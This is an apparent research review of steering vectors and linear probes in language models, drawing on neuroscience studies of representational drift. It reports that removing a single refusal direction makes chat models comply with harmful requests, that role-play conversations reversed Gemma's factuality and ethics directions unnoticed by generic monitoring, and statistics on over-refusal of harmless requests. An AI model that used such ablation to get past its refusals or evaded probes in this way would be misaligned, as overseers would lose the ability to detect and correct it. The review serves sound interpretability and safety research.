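The coding direction for *x* is (1, 0) in both contexts, so its parallelism score is 1. The effect changes sign because the context determines which neuron is above its threshold. The gradient is (1, 1) in the first context and (−1, 1) in the second, so its dot product with (1, 0) is +1 and −1 respectively. A test that averaged over equal numbers of inputs from both contexts would show no effect.

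The formula requires a small α. In the example, once α exceeds 3, the silent neuron starts to fire and cancels any further change, so the output stays at 10 in the first context and −10 in the second. Engineers often use strong vectors, and the gradient at the starting point only roughly predicts their effect. But computing the gradient takes little compute, and anyone with a model's weights can check the sign of *v* · ∇*f*(*h*) in each context before steering.

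Little computation remains near the end of a language model, and the fixed readout becomes a fair approximation. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) found that a consistent effect across contexts can be harmful. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model always answered that it followed, even when the first statement was that Alice is married to Bob and the second that Alice is married to Alice. A vector added at layer 13 of 16 corrected every such error when they applied it only to contradictions. When they also applied it to rules that the model already handled correctly, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, because the vector controlled the choice of label rather than the reasoning and pushed answers towards "contradiction" in both contexts.

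### Factuality and ethics during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that a conversation can reverse a direction in a language model. Their main experiments used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They wrote yes/no questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half with the correct answer "no". Some were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

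The team gave the model each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream at that word. They trained a linear probe on 90 per cent of the generic questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, and kept the rest for testing. They trained a second probe, for ethics, on questions about right and wrong. To track a probe through a conversation, they subtracted its score for the wrong answer to each question from its score for the right one and added up the differences. This total, the margin, is negative when the probe scores the wrong answers higher overall than the right ones.

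In a simple game, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with false answers followed. The instruction alone greatly reduced the margin between factual and non-factual answers, and the examples then made it negative. The ethics direction also reversed. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent, as the game required. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suspected that their probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

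To separate the two, the team trained a new factuality probe on questions from fresh chats and opposite-day chats, always labelled by the facts. Mixing the two contexts cancels the interaction component between them, but not interactions with contexts missing from the training data. The team chose the layer partly by the probe's performance on the conversations they were about to test, which gave them the best chance of finding a stable direction.

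The new direction still reversed in two test conversations. One, from an earlier publication, was about the model's own consciousness. The other was the role-play about chakras, in which the model eventually declared itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the team replayed the text as though it had and asked questions at different points. The margin stayed roughly stable for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers, shown in the next table as percentages correct, changed in much the same way.

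| Questions | Fresh chat | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

A company that monitored the model with generic test questions would have seen almost nothing wrong. The truth direction that reverses for negated statements does so whenever the word "not" appears, but here the effect of the same question reversed because of the preceding text.

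The reversals were similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. After the chakra conversation, one more exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies moved the margin partway back. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely moved the margin, and one about a language model that becomes conscious moved it slightly.

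Lampinen and colleagues think this pattern fits role-play, in which the activations reorganize to suit the role the conversation gives the model, and its underlying knowledge need not change. The argument between two copies of the model is the best evidence for this, because the model's knowledge is unlikely to change with every message. The stories are weaker evidence because they differ from the conversations in other ways besides being explicitly fictional.

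Larger models were more susceptible. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, perhaps because it uses long contexts less. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B reversed in the opposite-day test but was unsuitable for the others, because even in a fresh chat it answered only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions correctly.

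The steering experiment used a different direction, which Lampinen and colleagues fitted at the token just before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "yes". They again used both fresh and opposite-day chats. Steering with this direction made Gemma say "yes" more often in a fresh chat and "no" more often after the chakra conversation. After the consciousness conversation, it had much the same effect as in the fresh chat.

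The gradient argument implies that a change in the code's direction cannot explain the chakra result by itself, so the later layers must have responded differently. In the consciousness conversation, the factuality probe read the relevant answers backwards, but steering kept its usual sign. A reversed probe reading therefore doesn't imply a reversed steering effect. An engineer who tested this vector only in that conversation would have thought it safe for long chats.

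Lampinen and colleagues state most of the experiment's limits. They tested few conversations and few concepts, and asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. The steering direction came from a different token, so steering with it does not test whether the factuality direction has a causal role. Nobody has identified the mechanism behind the reversals. The steered trait was a tendency to say "yes" rather than a value, so a vector for honesty might behave better or worse.

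### A vector that follows the model's own preference

A signal's effect can also reverse without a long conversation. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector for Gemma 3 4B by averaging the difference between its activations for correct and wrong answers. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety, and found that its effect depended on which answer the model initially preferred. The vector raised the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the other answer, even when the preferred answer was wrong.

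Yu and colleagues argue that directions of this kind represent the probability the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is correct. They support this with probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to recognize which one the model gave the higher probability. On a set of school science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a baseline that ranked answers by the average log-probability of their words. The probe could do this without seeing a correct answer in training because the answer the model gives the highest probability is usually correct.

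If the same holds for safety vectors in general, they would help least where the model most needs correcting. But the reversal comes from one small model and two datasets with fixed answer options. It also concerns which answer gains more, not how often the model's answer changes. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma was the most stable model in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, so stability over a conversation does not prevent this kind of reversal.

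### Reading directions and steering directions

The best direction for reading a concept is often not the best for changing it, even within one context. Suppose one unit's activity is the concept's value (+1 or −1) plus noise, and a second unit carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first to remove the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). The difference of means is (2, 0), because only the first unit changes with the concept. Steering along the probe's weights would therefore also change the second unit's activity, and later layers might react to that.

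Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions all the way from one extreme to the other. Their directions have the form

*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how the activations vary together within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, as a good probe does, and a very large λ gives the plain difference of means. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally, so no direction could win just by pushing harder.

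In Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was, for both truthfulness and sentiment. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering with the difference of means. For sentiment the two steered about equally well, so how much steering effect is lost by reusing a probe depends on the concept.

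The effect of steering also depends on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports that a probe could read concepts with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering at early layers had no effect. Steering at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while steering at layer 13 did nothing. Billa predicted the effect of steering much better than probe accuracy did by applying the model's final output weights to an earlier layer's activations and checking whether the right word ranked first. Across 24 concepts and five models, the best score on this test had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

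The gradient argument explains why such a test works. In late layers the gradient is close to the output weights, so a vector that lines up with them has a predictable effect. But Billa's main experiments all had one-word answers. A vector for honesty has no single output word to line up with, so the test may be less useful for values.

Other experiments also suggest that a direction that can be used to read a property may not be effective for steering it, with some exceptions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received conflicting instructions, such as to answer in JSON and in plain text. The direction that best separated the outcomes had a steering score of only 0.156, while the average of four probe directions, one for each kind of conflict, scored 0.530. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven ways of choosing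 a direction for answer correctness, including using the weights of a working probe, but none consistently changed how often the model was right. By contrast, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that the direction for which language a model is writing in can be both read and steered, although the best layer for steering varies between models and language pairs.

A vector can also steer a model's behavior well when the activations during that behavior don't align consistently with it. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) built vectors that discourage models from calling external tools, such as a program that runs code. Adding one of these vectors when Mistral-7B was about to start a new section of its answer cut its tool calls on mathematical problems from 3.90 to 0.56 per question, while removing that direction raised them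 to 4.82. Yet the model's activations when it called a tool were widely scattered and fell into two clusters, whereas they should have pointed consistently away from the vector if the model represented tool use along a single direction. Chen and colleagues leave open why the vector works.

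## Drift of neural codes and of model directions after further training

Over weeks, different neurons can come to carry a piece of information about a familiar task, even though the animal performs as well as before. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. A decoder fitted to the first day's recordings gradually stops working as a result. A steering vector saved from a language model could likewise stop working after the model is trained further.

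### Drift in parietal and olfactory cortex

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, followed neurons in the parietal cortex of five mice for about a month. The mice, which had already mastered the task, ran through a virtual T-shaped maze where the pattern on the first part of the walls determined whether a left or a right turn earned the reward. Mice need the parietal cortex for this task, since suppressing activity there in other mice cut accuracy from about 85 per cent to just above chance.

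For each neuron, the team fitted a model that predicted its activity from the mouse's position, running, turn and reward on one day, then tested the model on other days. Only about 7 per cent of neurons kept a consistent relationship with behaviour over 10 to 20 days. Yet the share of active neurons and the decoding accuracy of the whole population were similar every day. A decoder trained on one day became less accurate as the days passed but stayed above chance. Most of the neurons that changed had gained or lost a preference for one type of trial. Only 4.7 per cent had reversed their preference, which harms a fixed decoder more than losing it does because the neuron's activity then indicates the wrong type of trial.

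Drift was faster and more complete in the piriform cortex, the first cortical area to process smells. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) tracked 379 neurons in six mice over 32 days, and only 2.8 per cent responded stably to the test odours. Responses on one day explained 52 per cent of the variance in responses 8 days later, but only 8 per cent after 32 days. An explained variance of 8 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, or an angle of roughly 74 degrees. The accuracy of a classifier that used the first 200 milliseconds of the response fell from 74 to 33 per cent, with chance at 25 per cent.

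Schoonover and colleagues reported that the neural codes for odours drifted by 1.0 to 1.3 degrees a day in mice. Pairing an odour with a shock made it important to the mice, which went on fleeing from it, but its code still drifted about as fast as the others. Daily exposure to an odour slowed the drift to 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours, but the rate returned to 1.0 once the exposure stopped.

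### Stable codes for movement

Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, found much more stability in areas that plan, control and sense movement. They recorded from six monkeys, some for two years, as the monkeys reached for targets. The electrodes picked up different neurons over time, so the researchers could not follow individual cells. Instead, they reduced each day's activity in motor cortex to its ten main patterns and looked for the linear transformation that best matched one day's patterns to another's.

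In one monkey, the matched patterns were 93 per cent as similar across days as across two blocks of trials on the same day, compared with 38 per cent without matching. A decoder of hand movements trained on one day worked almost as well on later days when given the matched activity, while decoders that read the recorded activity directly got much worse. The matching corrects for the change of neurons at the electrodes, but it would also correct for real linear drift, as Gallego and colleagues acknowledge. The result therefore doesn't show whether a fixed readout of the same cells would have kept working.

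Jensen, Harpaz and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, recorded the same neurons for weeks in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat did this with its own consistent sequence of movements. Neurons in the motor cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to control learned movements, kept firing at the same points in the sequence. The similarity between recordings decayed slowly, with a time constant of 29 days in motor cortex and 87 days in the striatum, but small changes in how the rats moved could explain the decay.

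### Is it drift, or has the behaviour changed?

The same explanation might account for some of the drift in other areas. Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, reanalysed recordings from mice that watched the same 30-second film in two blocks more than an hour apart. The visual cortex's response stayed similar in mice whose behaviour stayed similar, and changed most in mice whose pupil size, a sign of arousal, changed most between the blocks. An experimenter who tracked only the film and the neurons would have mistaken the effect of arousal for drift. These recordings lasted hours, though, while the main experiments on drift lasted weeks.

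Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tested whether changes in where people look could contribute to drift. Fourteen people looked freely at photographs in six sessions over two to four weeks, and some of the photographs appeared in every session. Where people looked differed more between sessions that were further apart in time. Yuan and colleagues then dimmed the parts of each photograph that a person had looked at less and fed the result to an artificial vision network with fixed weights, so that only its input changed. The network's activations differed more between distant sessions than between close ones in all four of the layers they examined. This shows that changes in gaze could produce apparent drift, but the study recorded no brain activity, so it doesn't show how much of the drift in real brains they explain.

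Changes in behaviour can't explain all of the drift in neural codes. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* measured changes in the angle of line that each neuron prefers, a property that running and arousal barely affect. Excluding the half of the changes most exposed to differences in behaviour had little effect on the overall drift.

*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (Peters, Hope and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest test. The researchers imaged more than 110,000 neurons in four regions of cortex while six mice ran round a figure-of-eight maze over 47 days. A robotic headstage recorded each mouse's position, speed, acceleration and the force it applied. The correlation in population activity between sessions fell from 0.47 for neighbouring sessions to 0.12 for the most distant. When the researchers removed the part that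 the measured behaviour could explain, the time constant of the decay rose only from 9.5 to 11.4 sessions, or from about 33 to 40 days. Unmeasured behaviour, such as where the mice were looking, could still have contributed.

Motor cortex drifted about as fast as the other three regions in these mice, but it was nearly stable in Jensen and colleagues' rats. However, Peters and colleagues measured how neurons responded to places in a maze, while Jensen and colleagues measured activity locked to a precise, heavily practised movement. It is quite possible for one code in an area to stay stable while another drifts.

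### How behaviour can survive a changing code

Suppose a downstream neuron adds up the activity of two neurons with equal weights. Initially, one neuron fires 10 more spikes for a left turn than for a right turn, and the other doesn't distinguish them. A month later, their roles have swapped. The code has turned by 90 degrees, from (10, 0) to (0, 10), but the sum still differs by 10 spikes between left and right turns, because changes along (−1, 1) don't affect it. Redundancy also limits the effect of drift. If a hundred neurons contribute equally to a readout and ten stop firing, the signal drops by only a tenth. If neither condition holds, the readout's weights have to keep changing with the code.

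Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, used Driscoll and colleagues' data to test how well a fixed decoder works as the neural code drifts. They trained linear decoders to read a mouse's position, speed and heading from 100 to 150 neurons over one to two weeks. Decoders trained on a single day did worse the further the test day was from the training day. A single decoder trained on all the days together did much better, and only slightly worse than a new decoder trained for each day. It also did better than it would have if the code had drifted randomly at the same rate, so the drift must have affected the directions that carry information about behaviour less than random drift would.

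Drift still overlapped with those directions more than chance would predict, and Rule and colleagues conclude that it would eventually destroy any fixed readout. Letting the decoder's weights change by about 12 to 25 per cent between sessions was enough to prevent this, and the decoder then performed nearly as well as the fresh decoders. A simple learning rule that corrected the weights after each error kept up with the observed drift by changing them about 10 per cent a day, but random drift would have required changes of 93 per cent a day. The brain would need some error signal to drive such corrections, and nobody has yet identified one for this task.

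How much of its response a fixed readout loses depends on the total angle through which the code has turned. If the coding direction starts as (1, 0) and the readout keeps those weights, then after a turn of θ the direction is (cos θ, sin θ) and the readout's response is cos θ times its original value. The next table assumes a turn of 3 degrees at each step. In one case the direction continues turning in the same plane, and in the other each step is in a new random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

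| Steps | Angle, same plane | Signal left | Angle, random steps | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30° | 87% | 9° | 99% |
| 20 | 60° | 50% | 13° | 97% |
| 30 | 90° | 0% | 16° | 96% |
| 40 | 120° | −50% | 19° | 95% |

The size of each step is therefore a poor predictor of the eventual damage. In both cases, the cosine between consecutive versions of the code is 0.999, so comparing each version only with the one before would reveal nothing wrong. Detecting the damage requires a comparison with the version on which the readout was trained.

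The same cosine applies to a steering vector if the later layers now read the feature along its new direction. After a turn of 30 degrees, the old vector keeps 87 per cent of its intended effect, but it also has a component at right angles to the feature, half as long as the vector itself, which may disturb something else. Raising the steering strength to make up for the loss also increases any disturbance.

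### What changes in a language model

A deployed model with frozen weights does not drift from day to day. When a direction reverses within one conversation, the cause is a change in context.

A monitoring probe can still appear to drift, for the same reason Yuan and colleagues' vision network did. If users start writing in another language or asking about other subjects, the probe's accuracy may fall even though the model hasn't changed. An engineer can check for this by saving the model's activations on a fixed set of prompts and running those prompts again later. If the activations are the same, the fall in accuracy comes from a change in what users are writing.

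Further training is the closest counterpart in language models to drift in the brain. Developers usually begin with a base model, which only continues text, and fine-tune it on instructions and human preferences to make a chat model. They may then fine-tune it again for medicine or coding, or to fix a fault. Each round changes both the weights that write a feature into the residual stream and the weights that read it. These can change together and leave the model's behaviour intact, but a steering vector saved before the training isn't updated with them. It stays fixed, like the decoder that Driscoll and colleagues trained on the first day, while the brain's own readout can adjust.

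A vector found in one model has no particular meaning in a new model trained from scratch, even if both have the same number of dimensions. Rotating a model's whole residual stream, along with the weights that read from and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so nothing makes the coordinates of one training run match those of another. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so an old vector is much more likely to keep its meaning in a fine-tuned model.

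### Geometric change as a warning

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, measured how much turning a base model into a chat model changes its internal geometry. Raju ran the same 200 prompts through 23 pairs of base and chat models with up to 7 billion parameters and recorded, for each model, the cosine distance between the final-layer activation vectors of every two prompts in a set. The drift score is 1 minus the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances, so it is zero if the pairs of prompts keep the same order of similarity.

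Raju's score averaged 25.1 per cent over the 23 pairs and 34.0 per cent for the Llama models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard way to compare networks, gave 12.9 and 6.5 per cent. Raju concludes that CKA misses much of the change, but the two scores have different units, so a score twice as large doesn't by itself mean the measure is twice as sensitive. Comparing different changes on Raju's score is more informative. In a separate set of 16 language models, storing the weights with 8 bits each instead of the usual higher precision gave a score of 0.74 per cent, and using 4 bits gave 3.6 per cent. Instruction tuning therefore seems to reorganize a model far more than compressing it does.

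Raju tested whether the score gives early warning of failure by adding increasing amounts of noise to 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector and don't write text. The score passed a 5 per cent alarm threshold before CKA did in 19 models and at the same noise level in the other seven. The lead was small, with the score passing the threshold at an average noise level of 0.123 and CKA at 0.136. Both measures tracked the loss of accuracy in classifying film reviews about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.94. A third measure, Procrustes distance, reacted much earlier but raised false alarms in 44 per cent of cases where accuracy had barely changed, compared with 7.3 per cent for the other two.

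The score can miss a serious problem for someone with a saved steering vector. Rotating all of a model's activation vectors together leaves every distance between them unchanged, so the score would be zero even if the rotation left the old vector at right angles to its feature. Raju describes his method as sensitive to rotation, which is true of a version that splits the dimensions into two halves, but the formula he gives for the base and chat models compares the complete distances.

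The neural code changed in this way in the mice that Peters and colleagues studied. The pattern of similarities between places in the maze had a correlation of 0.96 across sessions, so a score like Raju's would have shown little drift. But the activity itself had a correlation of only 0.33, so a fixed readout would have performed badly. After Peters and colleagues applied the best rotation from one session to the other, the correlation rose to 0.98. Part of that rise comes from the freedom to choose a rotation, since the same procedure reached 0.50 on scrambled data. In Schoonover and colleagues' piriform recordings, by contrast, the similarities between odours also changed, so no single rotation could have restored the code.

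If fine-tuning mostly rotates a model's activations, an engineer could estimate the rotation once, by running some ordinary text through the model before and after fine-tuning, and use it to correct every saved vector. If each feature moves in its own way, the engineer would need new examples to re-estimate each vector.

Raju's own results give another reason not to rely on a general drift score. He tested whether geometry predicts steering by adding a probe's weights to sentence embeddings and measuring how far the probe's accuracy fell. A version of his measure that used the task's labels predicted the size of the fall, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 across models. The version without labels, which he recommends for monitoring, had a correlation of only 0.10 on film reviews. The stability of a model's overall geometry can evidently reveal little about one particular feature. Even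 the high correlations come from a probe that reads the altered vector directly, with no later layers in between, and Raju lists language models that generate text as a next step.

None of these experiments builds a vector before fine-tuning and steers with it afterwards. Zeng and Wang's fine-tuning experiment comes closer, showing that training can change the angles between a feature's directions in different contexts. But those angles are between directions within one version of a model, not between the old version's direction and the new one's.

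### Re-testing a vector after an update

The direct test is to steer the updated model with the old vector, on the same questions as before, and compare the effect sizes. The engineer can keep the vector if the effect is about as large as before. If it has shrunk or reversed, the engineer can build a new vector from the same examples and test that too. If the new vector works, the direction has moved. If it also fails, the feature may no longer have a usable direction at that layer, or later layers may respond to it differently.

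The cosine between the old and new vectors is quick to compute and helps with diagnosis, but it can't replace the behavioural test. Braun's vectors for the same behaviour steered about equally well even when they were nearly at right angles. Even with a high cosine, the old vector may not work as before, because fine-tuning may have changed how later layers use the direction. The length of the activation vectors may also have changed, so the old steering strength may be too weak or too strong.

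Rebuilding a vector takes very little compute. With Braun's 250 pairs of examples, it requires 500 short runs of the model and no training. Estimating a rotation instead is therefore worthwhile only for someone who has lost the original examples or has a great many vectors to move.

Testing is the expensive part. Suppose a company checks a refusal vector in ten contexts, such as role-play, several languages and long conversations, with 200 questions in each and five strengths including zero. That makes 10,000 answers, or two million tokens if each answer is 200 tokens long, and a person or another model has to judge them. The company can save money by first testing only the strength it uses and the unsteered model, which requires 4,000 answers. It isn't safe to test only the contexts that the update was meant to affect, because fine-tuning changes weights that the other contexts use too.

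## Refusal: shared and category-specific directions

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that removing one direction made chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Models may also decline a request because they lack the abilities it needs or because it makes no sense. Later experiments tested whether the same direction controls these refusals, and whether it works across tasks and languages.

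### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions for 11 categories of request in chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven categories concern safety or sensitive content, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that treat the model as a person, are incomplete, are ambiguous, or ask for something the model can't do, such as transcribing audio. Each direction is the difference between the average activation vectors for 32 requests in that category and 32 ordinary requests.

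The cosine similarities between these directions in Gemma were typically 0.4 to 0.6. They ranged from 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, to −0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. The seven safety directions formed one cluster, and the other four formed another.

Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. At the strength Joad and colleagues used for their main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of harmful requests and at least 93 per cent of harmless ones, whichever direction they added. Differences between directions are hard to detect when Gemma refuses almost everything, so the results at lower strengths are more informative. The table gives the percentage of requests that Gemma refused.

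| Strength | Safety directions: harmful | Safety directions: harmless | Other directions: harmful | Other directions: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95–99 | 56–82 | 91–96 | 38–40 |
| 60 | 99–100 | 96–100 | 94–100 | 47–71 |

The four non-safety directions had about the same effect at strength 60 as the safety directions had at strength 30. They seem to act on the same mechanism, but more weakly at a given strength. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and barely changed Qwen's refusal rate.

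The directions changed how Gemma refused. With the direction for requests that treat it as a person, every reply in a sample of 25 cited the model's nature or limits, even when the request was harmful. With the direction for incomplete requests, Gemma claimed not to understand in 76 per cent of its refusals. The safety directions mostly produced objections about harm or illegality. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the direction for requests that treat the model as a person also produced safety objections most often.

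### How different directions can act as one control

A short calculation shows how directions that are far apart can have the same effect. Take *K* directions of length 1, with the same cosine *r* between every pair. Each has a dot product of 1 + (*K* − 1)*r* with their sum, and the sum has a squared length of *K*(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*). The cosine between each direction and the sum, and therefore the average, is

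√((1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*).

If 11 directions have pairwise cosines of 0.5, any two are 60 degrees apart, but each has a cosine of √(6/11), or about 0.74, with their average. If refusal depends only on the activation's component along the average, adding any one of the 11 has about 74 per cent of the effect of adding an equally long vector along the average. The part of each direction at right angles to the average then does not affect whether the model refuses, but it can still affect the wording.

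This calculation is idealized, since the real cosines are unequal and nobody has measured which direction the later layers respond to. Joad and colleagues' published cosines imply that the average of their directions has cosines of 0.57 to 0.96 with each direction. If the later layers responded to this average, the XSTest direction should have been the weakest because its cosine is the lowest, but it raised refusals faster than any of the four non-safety directions. The direction that controls refusal is therefore probably closer to the safety directions than the average is. The direction for help with crimes fits these results better, since its cosines are 0.40 to 0.57 with the four slower directions and 0.72 to 0.92 with the others.

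Measured cosines can also be too low when two categories contain requests about different subjects, because that difference enters their directions even if the part that produces refusal is identical. Joad and colleagues sorted the requests into 18 subject areas and found that every category covered many of them. They also rewrote requests to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject, and built new directions from the results. In one of six such tests, refusals that cited the model's limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five changed the count by seven or fewer, so there is modest evidence that the directions follow the kind of refusal rather than the subject.

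Small samples also lower cosines, because each average contains noise. The effect here is small, since directions from different samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99. Even if the same-category cosine is 0.96, noise would reduce a true cosine of 0.5 between categories only to 0.48.

The choice of comparison group can also raise the cosines between directions. Ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of ordinary requests for comparison. Suppose two categories have the averages (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), whose cosine is 0, and the ordinary requests average (0, 0, 1). Subtracting that average gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), whose cosine is 0.5. Typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are therefore poor evidence of a shared refusal mechanism. The steering results are better evidence, especially since the XSTest direction used its own harmless prompts and still worked like the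 rest.

Removing a direction revealed more differences than adding one. Gemma originally refused all the test requests. After Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety requests, it refused at most 15 per cent in each safety category, but still refused 34 to 45 per cent in the four non-safety categories. Joad and colleagues report that the three models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of non-safety requests, although the rate for incomplete requests was only 11 per cent in Llama and 15 per cent in Qwen. In another test, removing any single category's direction changed at most 14 per cent of Gemma's refusals.

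The idealized calculation suggests why adding a direction works more reliably than removing it. If the direction has a cosine of 0.74 with the control, adding it always increases activity along the control, but removing it leaves 1 − 0.74², or 45 per cent, of that activity.

### Shared and specialized features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the source of the shared effect. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few for each vector. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder multiplies each feature by its activity and adds up the results. The method can separate some of the features that a model stores in superposition.

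The dictionaries for Gemma had 16,384 features per layer. For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked the features by how much more often they were active for refused harmful requests than for answered harmless ones. Adding the average direction of a category's top ten features increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, much as the original directions had. Random sets of features had much weaker effects.

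Most of the highly ranked features were common to all the categories. Joad and colleagues report that 893 of the top 1,000 at layer 20 appeared in all 11 lists, but the true number can be at most 767, because by their own count two of the lists had only that many features in common. Even 767 would be a large overlap. But steering worked best with about ten features, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that have little to do with refusal. Other features were specific to a few categories, such as one for requests to draw pictures and another for legal disclaimers.

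Some shared features seemed to change meaning with the category. GPT-4 labelled one as commissioned messages that harm the public when it saw examples from all the datasets, but as requests for unsupported media when it saw only requests that models should decline for various reasons. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign that the features are sensitive to context. This is weak evidence of nonlinear mixing, because GPT-4 saw different examples each time, and a feature that simply responds to both kinds of request would have received the same two labels.

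### Over-refusal and the task

A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request, often because the request resembles a harmful one. For example, it may decline to translate an alarming sentence or to say whether the sentence's tone is positive. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared over-refusals with correct refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks that included translation, sentiment analysis and code-breaking.

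The activation vectors for requests that Llama wrongly refused were close to those for other requests for the same task and didn't cluster near those for harmful requests. The direction from answered to wrongly refused requests also varied with the task. At layer 17, its average over tasks had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests. Removing the direction for harmful requests reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones, so it was a poor remedy for over-refusal.

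Maskey and colleagues conclude that correct refusals share one direction across tasks, while over-refusals don't. Their evidence for the shared direction is weaker than their evidence about over-refusals because they treated four of the five tasks as harmless by definition, so the harmful requests were all either direct instructions or requests to rephrase harmful text.

Joad and colleagues found an even lower cosine, about 0.10, between the main refusal direction and the direction from harmless requests the model answered to harmless requests it wrongly refused. The direction for their "over-refusal" category is consistent with this because they built it by contrasting XSTest's unsafe prompts with its harmless ones. Adding a general refusal vector can thus cause over-refusal even though natural over-refusals lie mostly along other directions.

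### Recognizing harm and refusing

To refuse the right requests, a model has to recognize harm as well as decline. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by examining harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless requests that it had refused. They recorded activation vectors at the last token of the user's request, and again after the markers that end the user's turn. At the earlier position, the accepted harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests, and the refused harmless requests lay closer to other harmless ones. At the later position, both groups lay closer to other requests that had received the same response. In Llama 2, they found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the directions for harmfulness and refusal.

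Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the team needed a test to distinguish the two. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, steering along the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

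This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but it doesn't show that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm intact. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' forum post pointed out that answering "No" to this question isn't a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may simply promote words that usually express refusal. If so, the same vector would make a model more cautious when a user asks for something dangerous but less cautious when asked whether a request is dangerous.

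The same post reports that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. An exploratory study of the OLMo model, *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, likewise found that different kinds of harm share a structured space but not a single direction. The context-specific part of refusal may therefore lie largely in how the model detects harm, before it produces a refusal.

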